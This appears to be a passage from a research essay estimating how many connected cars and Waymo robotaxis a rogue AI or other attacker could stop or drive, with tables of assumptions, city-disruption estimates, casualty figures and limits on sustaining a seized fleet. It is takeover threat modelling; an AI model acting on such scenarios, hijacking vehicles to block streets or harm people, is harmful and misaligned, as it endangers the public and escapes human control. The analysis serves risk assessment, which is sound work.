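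Driverless taxis are much easier to count because a few companies own them. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would double the fleet in about ten weeks.

The other figures in this table are only orders of magnitude.

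| Machine | Number in use | How good is the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | 338 to 474 million worldwide | Two market estimates |
| Driverless taxis | 4,000 at Waymo; probably a few thousand more in China | Press report for Waymo; rough for China |
| Commercial drones | Hundreds of thousands in the United States alone | Rough |
| Self-steering tractors | Probably hundreds of thousands or more | No good count; one add-on kit accounts for 46,000 |
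| Driverless haul trucks | A few thousand | Rough |

RAND's count of robots is not much help here because Vermeer and colleagues based it largely on sales, which measure how many machines leave the factory, not how many are still working.

The categories are also broader than they sound. One source for the count is a Goldman Sachs forecast that *partially* autonomous cars will make up 10% of new sales by 2030. At today's sales, that would be nearly nine million cars a year, more than 2,000 times Waymo's fleet, and almost all would have a driver with a brake pedal. The drone figure comes from a Statista page on consumer electronics, so it probably consists mostly of small camera drones. The count is also worldwide, but Vermeer and colleagues compare it with the workforce of one country's government.

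### From machines in use to machines an attacker could use

A total like RAND's needs to be cut down in several steps before it says anything about an attack:

Usable machines = machines in use × share networked × share whose motion software can direct × share with a reachable common flaw × share that people fail to stop

Each share applies only to the machines left after the previous step. Multiplying the final number of machines by the hours each can run before it needs fuel, charge or repair gives machine-hours, a rough measure of how much the attacker could do. If the attacker only wants to stop cars, the estimate instead uses the hours until somebody gets them working again.

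Cars of one brand use the same servers and much of the same software, so a flaw tends to expose either nearly all of them or hardly any. An average such as 50% for the share of cars with a common flaw would describe neither outcome.

### Stopping one maker's cars

In the first case, an attacker wants to stop the cars of a large American maker. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, put the number of connected cars in the United States at about 50 million, or 20% of all cars in use. That implies 250 million cars in use, so a maker with a tenth of them would have 25 million.

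| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in use | 25 million | 25 million | 1 | Estimated |
| Share networked | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | Low value from 2019; high value assumed |
| Share that software can stop | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | Assumed |
| Share with a reachable common flaw | 5% | 90% | 18 | Assumed |
| Share that people fail to protect in time | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | Assumed |
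| **Cars stopped** | **5,000** | **9.6 million** | **about 1,900** | |
| Hours until they work again | 2 | 168 | 84 | Past repairs |
| **Car-hours lost** | **10,000** | **1.6 billion** | **about 160,000** | |

The two-hour figure is how long two carmakers took to fix their login servers after Shah and Curry's report. The 168-hour figure is one week, about how long Stellantis took to stop its hybrids from losing power.

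The estimated number of cars depends most on the assumption about the flaw. The evidence for that assumption is poor, because audits find individual flaws but can't show how many makers have one. Total car-hours depend even more on how fast the maker can undo the damage. Combining all the low values or all the high values somewhat exaggerates the range, since the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the inputs are probably related, because a maker careless enough to leave a serious flaw on its server may also be slow to notice an attack.

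Even in the high case, the attack would not bring Manhattan traffic to a standstill. If this maker's cars make up 10% of the traffic there and the attack stops 38% of them, it stops 3.8% of the cars on the road. The true share would be a little higher, because newer cars are more likely to be connected and people drive them more, but it would probably stay below the 10% that would hold up ambulances at rush hour. Vivek and colleagues got much worse results because they assumed the attack would stop every car the maker had sold, including old ones with no modem. Stopping more than 10% today would require an attack on three makers this size. In the low case, the attack would stop about one car in 50,000.

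Most of the 9.6 million cars would be parked during the attack, and millions of people would find the next morning that they couldn't drive to work. If a malicious update had ruined the control units, garages repairing a combined 20,000 cars a day would need 480 days to fix them all.

Consumer Watchdog wants every car to have a 50-cent switch that physically disconnects it from the internet. This could lower the share of cars left unprotected, if owners heard about the attack before it reached their cars. The switch would help less once a car had stopped, and a car already carrying malicious software might stop even after being disconnected.

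### Driving a fleet of taxis

In the second case, the attacker wants to choose where every car in Waymo's fleet goes, while the cars' own software does the driving.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in use | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 | Press report |
| Share networked | 100% | 100% | 1 | The service depends on it |
| Share whose motion software can direct | 100% | 100% | 1 | The cars drive themselves |
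| Share with a reachable common flaw | 2% | 100% | 50 | Assumed |
| Share that people fail to stop | 5% | 90% | 18 | Assumed |
| **Cars driven** | **4** | **3,600** | **900** | |
| Hours until they need charging | 2 | 10 | 5 | Assumed |
| **Car-hours** | **8** | **36,000** | **4,500** | |

In the low case, the attack spreads through an update that the company sends to 2% of its cars first. Staff notice the problem, and people stop all but four of the affected cars. In the high case, the attacker locks the staff out of the servers, the cars start with full batteries, and people have to chase them through the streets.

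The first three shares or counts are well known, unlike those for ordinary cars, so the uncertainty is in whether an attacker could get in and keep people from stopping the cars. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, the high case would rise fivefold, to 18,000 cars and 180,000 car-hours. Either of the two uncertain shares has a larger effect than that, but fleet size is the only input that is almost certain to grow.

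Waymo's cars are also spread across 15 American cities, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, which summarised Fast Company's review of city records. Waymo does not disclose the size of each city's fleet, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), but an even split of the 3,600 cars would give the attacker 240 in each city.

Stopping 240 cars at random would achieve very little. In the Manhattan simulation, 2,500 randomly stopped cars left more than 95% of the street network connected, although in one run they blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. An attacker who can drive the cars to chosen places may need far fewer to disrupt traffic than one who can only stop them. Four cars side by side close a four-lane street, so 240 could close 60 such streets. The Boston study suggests that a few dozen well-chosen closures might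 affect a large share of a city's journeys.

The other machines in the count are excluded at different steps: commercial drones because their flights are short, many self-steering tractors because software can't set them moving, and haul trucks because an attacker is unlikely to find a flaw that is reachable at every mine at once.

### A day of disruption

An AI could disrupt a city for a day in the high cases but would fall far short in the low ones. Missy Cummings estimates that authorities need about 20 minutes to deal with a typical robotaxi obstruction, GSMinfo reports. At that rate, clearing 240 cars would take one crew 80 hours, or 20 crews four hours. The crews would need longer if the jam kept them from reaching the cars, or if cars that were still moving replaced the ones they had towed.

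During San Francisco's blackout, a few hundred driverless taxis disrupted traffic without any attacker, but the disruption ended the same night. To keep a city blocked for a week, an attacker would need to recharge the seized cars or capture new ones faster than people removed them. Stopping ordinary cars with a damaging update could disrupt life for much longer, because the cars would stay broken after the attacker lost access.

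### Targeted destruction

Consumer Watchdog estimated that a hack of a whole fleet at rush hour in major American cities could kill about 3,000 people, about as many as die on American roads in a month. The summary of its report presents this as a plausible scenario but shows no calculation.

The estimate of 3,000 deaths is probably too high for an attack that only cuts the cars' power. Stellantis' faulty update, for example, caused no crashes or injuries that the company knew of. If a tenth of the 9.6 million cars in the first table's high case were being driven when the attack came, 3,000 deaths would mean one for every 320 cars that stopped. An attacker who disabled brakes or jerked steering wheels at speed could kill far more people, and the estimate might be right for an attack like that, but no published experiment has done either remotely to more than one car at a time.

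Buildings and infrastructure are harder to destroy with cars. A 2.3-tonne taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has about 0.22 megajoules of kinetic energy. All 3,600 taxis together would have about 0.8 gigajoules, equivalent to 190 kilograms of TNT, but spread across 3,600 separate collisions. The taxis could kill people in a crowd, but only if the attacker had also replaced the software that brakes for pedestrians.

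### Weeks of productive work

The stopped cars in the first case would not help an AI move goods or keep its computers running. The 3,600 taxis could move 1,440 tonnes at a time if each carried 400 kilograms, about as much as 60 large lorries. People would have to load and unload them, and the batteries would be flat by the end of the first day.

Waymo's fleet provides half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 a day for each car, because people look after the cars between trips. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) lists depot staff, who charge and maintain the cars, among the things the company needs to grow. If each of 4,000 cars needs plugging in twice a day, and each time takes a person five minutes, charging alone would require about 670 hours of work a day, or some 80 people on eight-hour shifts. An AI with money might be able to hire that many people,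 but they would have to work in depots at publicly known addresses, using electricity that the authorities could cut off, while the police were looking for the cars.

Repairs would take more skill. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 22 of 96 robots had at least one fault. Of the 30 faults, 19 began with a computer or network problem, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready to start. The computer and network problems lasted a median of 15 minutes. These robots were not taxis, so the rate doesn't carry over directly, but it shows how often a working fleet needs attention even when nobody is contesting control of it. An AI might clear some of the software faults itself, but it would need people or other robots with hands to replace a worn joint or a broken sensor.

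Seized machines would be even less able to maintain power and computing, and a larger fleet wouldn't change that. When a transformer burns out or a cooling pipe bursts at a data centre, somebody has to bring a spare part, fit it and test it, and a seized taxi could at most drive the technician there.
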